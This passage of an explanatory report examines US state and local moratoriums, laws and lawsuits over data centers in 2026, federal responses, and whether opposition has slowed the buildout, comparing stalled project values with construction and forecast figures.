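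The same day, Mills signed an executive order setting up a 15-member advisory council, with recommendations due in January 2027. The failed override left Maine without a pause on data centers, but six days earlier Mills had signed the repeal of the state's subsidies for them.

Vermont's legislature also passed a bill, HB 727, but Republican Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, saying the state already had rules to address concerns about data centers. Legislators there also tried and failed to override the veto.

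### New York's pause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. The act would put a one-year pause on new state permits for data centers of 20 MW or more and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. Its sponsors originally wanted a three-year pause, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud*.

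Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, didn't sign the bill. On July 14, after the second quarter had ended, she issued her own pause in Executive Order 62. A member of her administration called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued, according to *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), an article by the law firm Foley.

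The order stops the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. This would delay many sites that need air permits, even if their town had already approved the zoning. The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research, and any project whose application the department had already deemed complete. It doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can continue.

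In a press release on WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, Hochul's office says the pause will last up to a year. But Foley points out that the order has no fixed end date. It lasts until the state finishes studying how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities, and environmental studies often run late.

The order also gave the state's development agency 60 days to write guidance for towns negotiating with developers for benefits such as money for child care or infrastructure. This could help small towns, because a town board may be negotiating its first such deal with a developer that has already done a dozen.

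Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion, about 15% of the $68 billion that Data Center Watch counted nationwide in the second quarter. Foley reports that requests to connect data centers to the New York grid totaled nearly 12 GW as of May. Building that much capacity would cost around $120 billion at $10 million per megawatt. Much of it was probably speculative, and the moratorium may not have stopped some projects because they had complete applications or needed no state permit.

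### The pause in Texas

Texas's legislature didn't meet in regular session in 2026, so in June Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, published recommendations for lawmakers to consider in 2027. In early August, he ordered an audit and a statewide pause on grid connections for data centers. The pause will last until ERCOT, the state's grid operator, completes the audit, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

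A pause on connections suits Texas, where large users had asked ERCOT for nearly five times as much power as the grid's record demand. An audit could separate real projects from those that exist only as a request, but the pause also stops developers who have land, customers and financing. A site that generates all its own power might avoid the pause, but it would then need air permits and gas.

In both New York and Texas, the governor acted alone, although *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt* (Moran, 2026) credits lawmakers with stopping projects. The "thousands" in the headline may also be an overcount, since many requests to connect to the grid are speculative.

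Both orders came after June, so they cannot have added to Data Center Watch's second-quarter count. They could make the third-quarter count hard to interpret, because if Data Center Watch classifies every project affected by a state order as delayed, the total could rise by tens of billions of dollars without any new local campaigns.

Other states had been slow to copy New York by early August, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Cities and counties were still imposing most of the new moratoriums.

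### Republican and Democratic states

Ten of the 16 states on Debtwire's list had Republican governors and six had Democratic ones. Republican-led states have regulated data centers too, but they have tended to choose different rules from Democratic-led states.

States with Republican governors passed seven of the ten laws meant to protect other electricity customers. States with Democratic governors passed four of the five laws that dealt mainly with taxes and incentives, although a Republican legislature wrote Arizona's. Republicans can easily support a rule that makes companies cover their own costs because they can present it as opposition to subsidies, whereas ending a tax break can look like a tax increase. Democrats may also find it easier to tax technology companies when the money could go to schools or health care.

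The three legislatures that passed a moratorium, in Maine, Vermont and New York, all had Democratic majorities. Moratorium bills in the Republican-controlled legislatures of Georgia, Oklahoma, South Dakota and New Hampshire died without a floor vote.

Governors' orders show less of a pattern. Debtwire describes the seven governors who had acted by June 14, four Democrats and three Republicans, as split broadly along party lines. But Ohio's Mike DeWine, a Republican, paused tax exemptions nine days before Illinois's JB Pritzker, a Democrat, announced he would do the same. Republican governors in Utah and Wyoming told state agencies to protect water and the grid while still allowing development. New Jersey's Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat, set out a plan that would also require union labor. Abbott's pause in August was the most sweeping order from a Republican.

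President Trump strongly supports data centers, but MultiState found that federal policy had little effect on state lawmakers, even in Republican states. State legislators answer to constituents who are worried about their electricity bills, many of whom voted for Trump.

Lawmakers in both parties have also mostly avoided the subject of AI. Bernard found almost no objections to AI itself in state bills, although such objections motivate some of the activists. This may have helped the bills pass, since a legislator who likes AI can still vote to make a data center pay for its own substation.

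### When the state overrides local officials

State law can also take decisions about a data center away from the people who live near it. Counties and cities have only the powers their state gives them, and some have fewer than residents expect.

Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, have almost no zoning power. When Hood County considered a moratorium on new data centers, a state senator wrote that the county had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action. The county commissioners then rejected the proposal, according to Fitzgerald, in *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials*. The threat was enough to stop the moratorium even though no court had ruled on the county's authority. Later in 2026, Abbott's order imposed a statewide pause, which shows how much more power the governor has over these projects than a county does.

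West Virginia went further with HB 2014, a 2025 law that created a program for "high impact" data centers and for microgrids, which are small power networks that can run apart from the main grid. Sites that the state certifies under the program are exempt from local zoning, noise and land-use ordinances. Residents can still speak at a county meeting, but the county commission can't block a certified site by refusing to rezone the land. A 2026 law, HB 4983, authorizes the state's commerce department to certify these sites.

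Counties had more success defending their tax revenue from HB 2014 than their zoning powers. An earlier version of the bill would have sent local tax revenue from data centers to the state, and counties won changes before it passed, Data Center Watch reported.

Most of the siting laws from 2026 preserve or strengthen local control, unlike West Virginia's. Florida's law protects that control, and Virginia's noise law leaves existing zoning powers alone. Indiana's HB 1210 requires some data centers to reach an agreement with local officials before they can use a state tax break, which gives the officials bargaining power. But if a state begins losing projects it badly wants because of local refusals, its legislature could pass a law like West Virginia's.

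### Have any of the rules worked?

It is too early to say much about the 2026 laws. Governors signed most of them between March and June, and a large data center takes at least a year to build, so hardly any new site can have been billed under them. Dominion's new rate class doesn't begin until January 2027. Even then, Virginia households may not notice a difference, because the rate is meant to prevent future increases rather than lower current bills.

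In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved a tariff for AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. They must also prove that they can afford it. Data center requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW before the tariff to about 13 GW after it.

Developers in Ohio gave up more than half of the capacity they had requested once they had to promise to pay for most of it even if they didn't use it. Many of the requests were probably speculative, since a company with a customer and financing has little reason to abandon a site over such a promise. Ohio therefore probably didn't lose 17 GW of data centers. Texas's 2025 law on grid requests seems to have had a similar effect.

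Removing speculative requests should help other customers, but nobody appears to have measured how much households in either state have saved. Measuring the savings would require estimating what the utilities would have built without the rules.

There is even less evidence on how state rules affect siting. If a state's rules were driving developers away, proposals should fall there and rise in similar states nearby. But states often act just after a surge in proposals, when the number might have fallen anyway. More than 8 GW of New York's requests arrived in 2025, so a drop in 2027 wouldn't prove that Hochul's order caused it.

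Bernard doubts that studies, modest regulations and smaller tax breaks will slow construction much, given how badly technology companies want computing power. He is probably right about most of the 30 laws on Debtwire's list. A hyperscaler planning a $10 billion campus can pay for a substation and a noise study, and might accept the higher taxes too. But while the pauses in New York and Texas last, a company can't get around them just by paying more.

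## How have developers and the federal government responded?

Technology companies have responded to the opposition mainly by promising to cover more of their own costs. The federal government has encouraged those promises and made its own permits easier to get, but it has left most local zoning alone.

### Promises to pay for power

On January 12, 2026, President Trump wrote that big technology companies must "pay their own way" and that Microsoft would make major changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Tech Giants Must Bear Cost of Data Center Electricity* (2026). The Daily Herald noted that many of the neighbors worried about data centers lived in areas that otherwise supported him. On January 13, Microsoft published its plan, promising to ask for electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, to replenish more water than it uses, and to stop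 asking towns for property tax cuts.

On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), a broader promise to build, bring or buy enough new generation for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades they need. The companies also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay for the power set aside for them whether or not they use it. They made vaguer commitments to hire and train local workers and to share their backup generators during shortages "whenever possible".

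If companies kept their promise about new generation, households would benefit more than they do from most state large-load tariffs. A data center that adds as much supply as it uses shouldn't push up prices in a regional power auction. But a large power plant usually takes longer to build than a data center, and the pledge doesn't require the plant to open first.

The pledge is also nonbinding, Boak and Daly (2026) reported in *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* when Trump expanded it on July 23. By then 23 governors, all Republicans, had signed it, along with at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (2026), the expanded pledge covers 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, though that figure doesn't measure how much anyone will save.

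Trump said electricity bills would fall. The consulting firm ICF estimated that rising demand could instead increase them by 15% to 40% by 2030, and energy market experts had doubted from the start that the pledge would shield households, according to *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026). In California, the industry opposed a bill to protect customers from price increases caused by data centers. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the consumer group Utility Reform Network, complained to Boak and Daly that companies were signing the pledge while fighting state efforts to make them keep it. A company could have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but an unenforceable pledge protects households much less than a utility contract does.

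There is little sign that the pledge reassured the public. In Annenberg's polls, opposition to local data centers rose sharply in the months after the March signing, though it might have risen further without the pledge.

### Gas plants at the data center

A company that has promised to supply its own power can do so by building a plant beside the data center. Trump said in an August interview that data centers weren't taking power from the grid because they were building their own plants. Some are, but others still draw on the grid, according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). Chevron has agreed to power a large Microsoft data center in West Texas with natural gas for 20 years, according to a video accompanying Hallas's *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* (2026).

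Developers who generate their own power from gas on site don't have to wait for a grid connection, and this reduces the risk that other customers will pay for new power lines. But the neighbors get a power plant as well as a data center, and people who had no strong opinion about the data center may object to the plant. A site that never connects to the grid also doesn't help cover the grid's fixed costs.

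Gas turbines can also lead to lawsuits. The Clean Air Act lets "any person" sue over a violation of an emission standard after notifying the government (Arnold & Porter, *Fast Tracked but Not Frictionless*, 2026). The NAACP has sued Elon Musk's SpaceXAI under the act. The Justice Department intervened and argued that it has the power to dismiss the case (Hoplamazian, *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers*, 2026). If the courts agree, residents will lose one of their few ways to enforce air pollution rules when the government chooses not to.

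The law firm Arnold & Porter warns that loosening permit requirements can backfire on developers who have no plan for dealing with the public. People who had no chance to comment on a permit may be more likely to challenge it in court, and by then changing the design costs much more.

### Water, money and earlier disclosure

In August 2024, Microsoft introduced a data center design that evaporates no water for cooling, and planned to pilot it in Phoenix and in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The investor Gavin Baker, whose defense of data centers circulated widely in August 2026, wants closed-loop cooling or recycled water to be mandatory for new projects, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). Towns would find a legal requirement easier to trust than a developer's promise.

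Baker's best example of the financial benefits is Quincy, Washington, where data centers make up more than half of the local property tax base. At the White House event in July, a school superintendent and a teacher from Richland Parish, Louisiana, credited Meta's data center with $50,000 bonuses for educators, Hoplamazian reported. A bonus that size is easier to notice than a slightly lower tax rate. But Quincy and Richland Parish already have data centers, so neither shows whether money would win over a town that is fighting one. In Nashville, the zoo refused DC Blox's offer of land, and the developer in San Marcos, Texas, lost its council vote even after strengthening its water commitments.

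Some lawmakers want to require such offers through community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises things like local hiring, investment or limits on water use. A Michigan bill would prevent a data center from getting site plan approval or a utility connection until its operator signs one, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The law firm advises developers to budget for these agreements early.

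Earlier disclosure seems more promising than a late offer of money. Staci Pies of INCOMPAS, a technology and telecommunications trade group, told Hoplamazian that builders' main hurdle is learning what a community wants and reaching a deal, which faster permits don't address. Tract's second proposal near Buckeye, Arizona, fits her argument, since the company talked to the authorities first and won the mayor's support. But this is only one case, and the new site may simply have bothered fewer people.

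### Advertising and political spending

At the end of August, the advocacy group Build American AI was preparing to spend $50 million defending data centers in key states, starting with Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios. The group is linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money). Innovation Council Action, a group led by former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, planned to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

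In November, supporters of restrictions on data centers won every local ballot measure on the issue in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The results give future donors little reason to think that money alone can win a local vote, though Build American AI may not have campaigned on those measures, and advertising may take time to change opinions.

### Suing the local government

Developers have also gone to court, with mixed results in 2026. They mainly argue that a local government can't reverse course after encouraging or approving a billion-dollar project (Miller, 2026, *Amid US community pushback on data centers, developers fight back in court*).

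| Place | The developer's argument | Result or latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | The county had no power to impose a moratorium | County repealed it, and the developer dropped the suit for $100,000 in legal fees |
| Hood County, Texas | Two projects were entitled to automatic approval | Judge dismissed the suit in July |
| Imperial County, California | An emergency moratorium requires an immediate threat | Court pressed the county in July to identify the harm |
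| Chatham County, North Carolina | Earlier approval and spending gave it a right to build | Pending in the summer |
| Lordstown, Ohio | The village had to apply the rules in force when it filed | State supreme court ruled for the village in October |

The Hill County case shows that even the threat of damages can lead a county to repeal a moratorium. In early May, county officials voted three to two for a one-year moratorium in areas outside city limits. RCM Hill, which had rights to buy 800 acres, sued in federal court for $100 million, or about $2,800 for each of the county's roughly 36,000 residents. By early June, the county had repealed the moratorium and adopted a checklist that requires developers to disclose how their projects would affect infrastructure and traffic, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). After the repeal, RCM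 Hill settled for a thousandth of what it had demanded.

RCM Hill had a strong argument because Texas counties, unlike cities, have almost no zoning power. In June, Hallas reported that San Marcos had voted to exclude data centers through its zoning, becoming the first Texas city to ban them, and that state senator Paul Bettencourt had promised to challenge the ban. Because San Marcos has zoning power, the Hill County case is a poor guide to how that challenge would turn out.

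The Lordstown decision is more important for developers who choose by-right sites to avoid a council vote. Bristolville 25 Developer wanted to build four data centers on land zoned for industry, where Lordstown then allowed them. It submitted a draft site plan in October 2025 and learned the next day that a ban was pending. The village council adopted the ban two weeks later, replaced it with a moratorium in January, and then extended the moratorium through 2026.

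The Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously on October 20 that the village could stop reviewing the plan, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026). The developer, Bristolville, had not finished the preliminary steps needed to apply for a zoning permit, so the village had no duty to act. A developer can buy land where data centers are legal, begin the approval process, and still be blocked if local officials change the rules before it can apply for a permit. The ruling applies only in Ohio, but DC Blox ran into a similar problem in Nashville.

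In Chatham County, ECO TIP West may have a better case because, if its account is true, it had much more than a draft plan. It was planning a 750 MW data center on land zoned for heavy industry when the county imposed a 12-month moratorium, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). The company says it had already spent more than $11 million in reliance on a county permit confirming that the project was allowed by right.

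Hastily adopted moratoriums seem most legally vulnerable when the government lacked the power to adopt them, when the law required an emergency and there was no real one, or when a developer had already gained a right to build. WilmerHale wrote before the Lordstown ruling that early results might suggest hastily adopted moratoriums are legally vulnerable, which now looks too simple.

Developers will probably file more lawsuits. They sued two New Jersey townships within a month over their bans, and one developer demanded $300 million, according to *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit* (McKillop, 2026). Small governments may give in to claims they could have defeated, because they can't afford to lose.

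Some developers argue that officials took too long. Companies in Hood County sued for automatic approval of proposed data centers, but a judge dismissed the lawsuit and let the county continue its review (Rivas Valenzuela, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*, 2026). Pennsylvania law can treat an application as approved when officials miss a deadline, but a judge recently allowed two people to continue their appeal against such a "deemed approval" for a 100-acre project in Muncy Township (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data center's 'deemed approval' can move*, 2026).

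Revising a project so that it needs no rezoning, as DC Blox did in Henrico County, Virginia, is often cheaper than suing. After Lordstown, developers who do this have more reason to file a complete application before neighbors notice, which will probably make the process even more secretive.

### Faster federal permits

Trump signed an executive order on July 23, 2025, to speed up federal permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, and for the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. He directed agencies to exempt more of these projects from long environmental reviews, simplify permits under clean air and water laws, and make federal land available.

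The Army Corps of Engineers now lets data center developers who need certain Clean Water Act permits skip the public notice period, according to Hoplamazian. The EPA has proposed letting developers begin construction before they have air permits. The Energy and Defense Departments have begun working with companies to build data centers at federal sites.

But Ben Schifman of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors faster construction, told Hoplamazian that he didn't think permitting for data centers had changed much overall, if at all. Local zoning, state and municipal permits, grid connections and equipment shortages usually hold projects up more than federal permits do. A data center on dry private land may need no federal construction permit.

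The federal government has no general power to zone private land. A president can tell federal agencies to approve their own permits faster, but can't order a county board to approve a rezoning. As MultiState points out, Trump's executive orders on data centers don't override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities.

A city generally can't use its zoning to block a project that a federal agency has approved on federal land. In the summer of 2026, the Bureau of Land Management approved a data center on public land within Boulder City, Nevada, without input from the city or an environmental assessment specific to the project. The city will still have to provide emergency services and some utilities.

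The city council voted unanimously to appeal. Lisa LaPlante, the city's communications manager, said residents had become more outspoken against data centers since the approval, and the city is now preparing its own rules. Representative Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, also asked the governor to suspend state tax breaks for data centers on federal land. The Bureau's approval let the developer avoid local zoning, but it may have increased opposition to data centers in Nevada.

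This approach also can't work everywhere. The federal government owns almost half the land in the 11 westernmost contiguous states, but only about 4% in the rest of the country, where many of the biggest zoning disputes have taken place.

### Trump's message to communities that refuse

On August 31, 2026, Trump wrote that a community would oppose data centers only if it wanted to end up "backwards and poor". He added that plenty of other places wanted them, according to NOTUS's *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up ‘Backwards’*. The remark frustrated some of his supporters, Axios reported.

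Other Republicans were more cautious. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said in September that data centers should supply their own power and "shouldn't be going places where there isn't support for them at the local level". On October 21, two weeks before the midterms, Trump moved closer to Thune's position. He wrote that he had "mandated" that large new data centers make their own electricity, and suggested they pay communities "dividends", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Desperate Data Center Pivot*. He also urged companies and local governments to "make deals", according to Raw Story's *Trump creates new problems for Republicans with overnight post on hot-button issue* (2026).

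A social media post doesn't create a legal requirement. To impose one, Trump would need a new law from Congress or an existing law that gave a federal agency the power to do so. But the post treated local consent as something companies might have to pay for, whereas in August he had mostly blamed communities for withholding it.

### Could Washington override local zoning?

Congress could probably limit local control over data centers, because they are part of interstate commerce. It has already done so for cell towers. Under a 1996 law, local governments still decide where towers go, but they can't prohibit wireless service altogether and must give written reasons for refusing a tower. A similar law for data centers could forbid countywide bans but keep ordinary zoning.

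No federal law or order overriding local control of data centers appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. In December 2025, Trump ordered his staff to draft a proposal for a national AI law that would override many state AI laws. The order said the proposal should generally leave state rules on data center infrastructure in place, except for "generally applicable permitting reforms". The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* treats that exception as a threat to local control. The phrase is vague enough to justify some concern, but the order didn't change any town's zoning.

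A House bill sponsored by Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, would have limited federal lawsuits over data center permits, but it wouldn't have forced towns to approve rezonings. The Judiciary Committee postponed the bill in March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026). Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, planned to vote against it because he thought no industry deserved special treatment, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

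Other Republicans have tried to protect local decisions. A bill from Rep. Tom Barrett would forbid federal agencies to override state or local zoning for data centers on non-federal land, according to his office's *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act*. Barrett introduced it on August 20, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10119 (119th) Legislative Design*. A bill from Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, would restrict developers' ability to sue local governments for rejecting data centers and deny federal tax incentives to developers without a binding community benefit agreement, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026).

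Bresnahan's bill would probably do more than Barrett's to help towns like those sued in New Jersey. But it could leave developers with little protection in court if officials break their own rules.

Bills on electricity costs have had more support from both parties but would change less. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act in July. It would only require states to consider standards that make large users pay for the equipment serving them, according to Business Journal Daily's *Legislation Aims to Shield Ratepayers from Data Center Costs*. A House committee approved a bipartisan bill on the subject by late July, but Husted failed to get his through the Senate before the election.

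### The proposed national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical House bill on June 24. The bills would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The halt would also apply to upgrades, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*.

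Unlike the moratoriums in New York and Texas, this one would not end until Congress passed major AI legislation. Congress has so far struggled to do that, so the pause could last for years. Its supporters may see that as an advantage, since technology companies would have a strong reason to help pass a law instead of blocking one.

More than 200 environmental groups have called for a national moratorium. Developers can avoid a local ban by moving to the next county, but they would have to leave the country to avoid a national one.

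The possibility that developers would leave the country is also the main argument against the bill. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China", according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. A moratorium wouldn't shut down existing data centers, so the United States wouldn't lose its lead immediately, but the harm would grow with each year that Congress failed to act. The bill would also stop projects in towns that want them.

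Neither chamber appears to have voted on the moratorium. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, as will Barrett's and Bresnahan's bills, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Three weeks after the midterms, local governments' bans and moratoriums were still reshaping the debate in San Diego County, according to *San Diego cities push back on data centers* (Goldwasser, 2026), while Trump insisted that companies build data centers in the United States.

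## Is opposition slowing the data center buildout?

By mid-2026, opposition hadn't slowed data center construction enough to show in national figures. Developers had more capacity under construction than ever before. Opponents were stalling many more projects than in 2025, but most of the projects stalled in 2026 wouldn't have opened for years. How serious the $68 billion looks depends heavily on which total it's compared with.

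### The $32 trillion forecast

Press reports have cited the $68 billion alongside a forecast that the world will spend $32 trillion on data centers by 2050. The forecast comes from *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* (2026), which the professional services firm PwC published on September 2. It covers capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips.

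PwC commissioned the forecast from Oxford Economics, an economic consultancy, which modeled 46 countries and territories. In the central case, annual spending rises from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2050, in 2025 dollars. The United States accounts for $15.1 trillion of the total, or 48%.

Oxford Economics estimated demand for computing by assuming that each country's use of digital services grows quickly and then levels off, and that richer economies use more. It converted this demand into megawatts and divided them among countries using 11 variables, such as electricity prices and the presence of large cloud companies. For the years up to 2030, it also accounted for projects already planned. Finally, it multiplied the megawatts by the cost of buildings and equipment.

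In the model, equipment (mainly chips and servers) is replaced every four to six years and makes up 70% of spending in 2026 and 93% by 2050. PwC estimates that each dollar spent on construction leads to about $12 of equipment spending later. Much of the $31.6 trillion would therefore replace equipment in existing data centers, which a county can't stop by refusing a rezoning. But a county that blocks a new building also prevents decades of spending on chips for it, and the developer's announced value for the project is unlikely to include that spending.

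PwC's projected spending total depends mainly on how quickly people adopt AI. In the faster case, every country adopts it at the pace of the United Arab Emirates, the current leader, and spending reaches about $50 trillion. In the slower case, companies buy fewer chips and then build less, which lowers the total by about $10 trillion. The gap between the two cases is about 400 times the $68 billion in blocked or delayed projects, and PwC gives no probabilities for either case.

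PwC lists "policy certainty and community consent" among five forces that will determine where the money goes, and warns that a lack of them can block expected projects. But the six variables it names from the model don't include local opposition. None of its alternative scenarios tests opposition either, although two cover tighter limits on chip exports and governments' wish to keep important computing at home. The forecast therefore can't show how much spending opposition might prevent.

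PwC advises the industry, and its outlook includes recommendations for investors and data center operators, so the firm has some interest in clients believing that the boom will last. The outlook does acknowledge that the later years would be harder to finance if earnings from AI were lower than expected.

### Why neither ratio measures lost construction

The $68 billion is about 0.2% of PwC's $31.6 trillion forecast, but it covers one country for three months, while the forecast covers most of the world for 25 years. If opponents blocked or delayed $68 billion of American projects every quarter until 2050, the total would be $6.8 trillion, or 45% of PwC's forecast for the United States.

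The opposition looks much larger when compared with current spending. If 48% of the $800 billion for 2026 is spent in the United States, American spending is about $384 billion a year, or $96 billion a quarter. The $68 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter equals about 71% of that quarterly spending.

This ratio is misleading too, because a project's announced value covers several years of work. Spread evenly over five years, the $68 billion would be $3.4 billion a quarter, or about 3.5% of the $96 billion. Comparing full project value with one quarter's spending would also mean that opponents stalled 135% of American spending in the first quarter, when $130 billion of projects stalled, and that share can't exceed 100%. Also, most of the stalled value is probably in delayed projects, which developers may still build.

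The $96 billion is also uncertain. Five technology companies planned to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). That is more than PwC's figure for the whole world, so PwC's may be too low. But if developers mostly leave chips out of their announced values, the stalled projects should be compared with spending on buildings, which is about 30% of the total, or $29 billion a quarter. They would then be worth more than two quarters of US data center construction.

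Announced values can be far from the eventual cost. Meta plans to spend $1 billion on a data center of up to 1.4 GW in Piqua, Ohio, according to *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem* (Herrera, 2026). At the $10 million per megawatt that developers quoted in Virginia, a 1.4 GW site would cost $14 billion, so the $1 billion presumably covers only a first stage.

It makes more sense to compare stalled proposals with other proposals. Industrial Info Resources' *As Data Center Construction Plans Soar* puts planned data center projects in North America, mainly in the United States, at more than $5 trillion. The $68 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter is under 1.4% of that, although many of the planned projects are speculative and opponents stall more of them every quarter.

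### What developers were building

The property firm CBRE tracks data centers for lease in eight major American markets, including Northern Virginia, Atlanta and Dallas.

| Date | Capacity under construction in CBRE's eight markets |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 6,350 MW |
| Mid-2025 | 5,243 MW |
| End of 2025 | About 5,995 MW |
| Mid-2026 | 7,481 MW |

The mid-2025 figure comes from GlobeSt's *Data center vacancy hits record low despite sharp growth in development* (2025). Applying the 24.8% growth that CBRE reported for the following six months gives the figure for the end of 2025.

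Construction was about 6% lower at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. Innis (2026), in *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies*, called this the first decline since 2020 and attributed it to project delays. Opposition increased sharply that year, but CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) attributes the decline to power-related delays. Construction was also at its lowest in mid-2025 and was already recovering in the second half of the year, when Data Center Watch found that opponents were becoming more active.

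The record in mid-2026 came right after the two quarters in which Data Center Watch counted 75 and 45 stalled projects. Completed capacity in the eight markets also grew by a third in a year, to 10,903 MW, and only 1.4% of it was vacant. Tenants had already leased 80% of the space under construction, up from 74% a year earlier.

Vacancy is low, and CBRE reports that rents for the largest spaces rose 6.7% in six months. Strong demand is a better explanation than opponents keeping supply down, because supply grew by a third.

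Signs of local limits are clearer in Northern Virginia, where capacity under construction rose by 16.5%, compared with 52.3% in Atlanta. CBRE attributes the slower growth to land and permitting constraints. Opposition probably contributes to those constraints, although a region with so many data centers would be running short of suitable land anyway.

CBRE's eight markets contain only a small part of what developers are building. JLL, another property firm, counted 66 GW under construction across North America in mid-2026, almost nine times CBRE's figure, and customers had committed to 95% of it (Steele, 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations*). JLL had counted 35 GW at the end of 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Hyperscale and AI Demand Push North American Data Centers Toward Industrial Scale* (2026).

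An increase of 31 GW in six months seems too large to take literally. JLL also reports that hyperscalers are building 28 GW for their own use, and if the midyear total includes that capacity but the earlier one didn't, most of the increase comes from wider coverage. Either way, JLL and CBRE found growth. Both earn money when companies lease and finance data centers, so they benefit when the market appears to be booming, but they also told their customers that local opposition had become a serious problem.

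### New proposals slowed

Opposition should slow proposals before it slows construction, and proposals did slow. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie found that developers announced 25 GW of new American capacity in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). They announced 36 GW in the first quarter of 2026.

*US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* (Connelly, 2026) describes that as a 19% fall, although it looks like a recovery. Wood Mackenzie must therefore have raised its figure for the end of 2025 to about 44 GW, probably because it found projects it had missed. It may raise the 36 GW figure too, so the latest quarter in a series like this will tend to look weaker than it was.

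Wood Mackenzie attributes the slowdown to waits for grid connections, a harder regulatory environment and developers' focus on projects they have already announced. Some of the regulation responds to opposition, but there is no good way to tell how much of the slowdown it explains. Fewer announcements don't necessarily mean fewer data centers. Total planned capacity grew from 241 GW at the end of 2025 to 331 GW three months later, and the share under active development rose from 33% to 43%.

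Opponents still have many proposals left to fight. Just over half of the projects had passed the permitting stage, but they were mostly the smaller ones and made up only 32% of the capacity. About 225 GW still needed permits or had not reached the permitting stage.

### Why the effect would take years to appear

A typical data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has its permits, according to Goldman Sachs research summarized by the American Public Power Association. If a county had approved a rezoning in May 2026 instead of rejecting it, the developer might have needed until early 2027 to finish the site plan, air permits and power agreement. The first building would then have opened between mid-2028 and early 2029, so the rejection can't have affected any completion figure published so far.

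Data centers that opened in 2026 mostly got their approvals in 2024 or early 2025. In its first report, finished in March 2025, Data Center Watch found only 16 stalled projects over about two years. The 2026 completion figures therefore mainly reflect approvals made when opposition was much weaker.

Figures for construction starts should show the effect earlier, perhaps in 2027. In October 2026, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described the delays and moratoriums as real but "not the whole story". The firm was tracking $160 billion of American projects due to start in the fourth quarter, according to its *Data Centers Drive Billions in U.S. Q4 Kickoffs*. Some of those projects will start late, as often happens.

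It will be hard to separate the effect of opposition from other causes of data center delays. In the past, about 72% of the capacity due within a year opened on time. Goldman Sachs now expects only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to open on time (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*), roughly in line with Sightline Climate's estimate for 2026. Goldman's analysts name shortages of parts and labor as the most common causes of delay.

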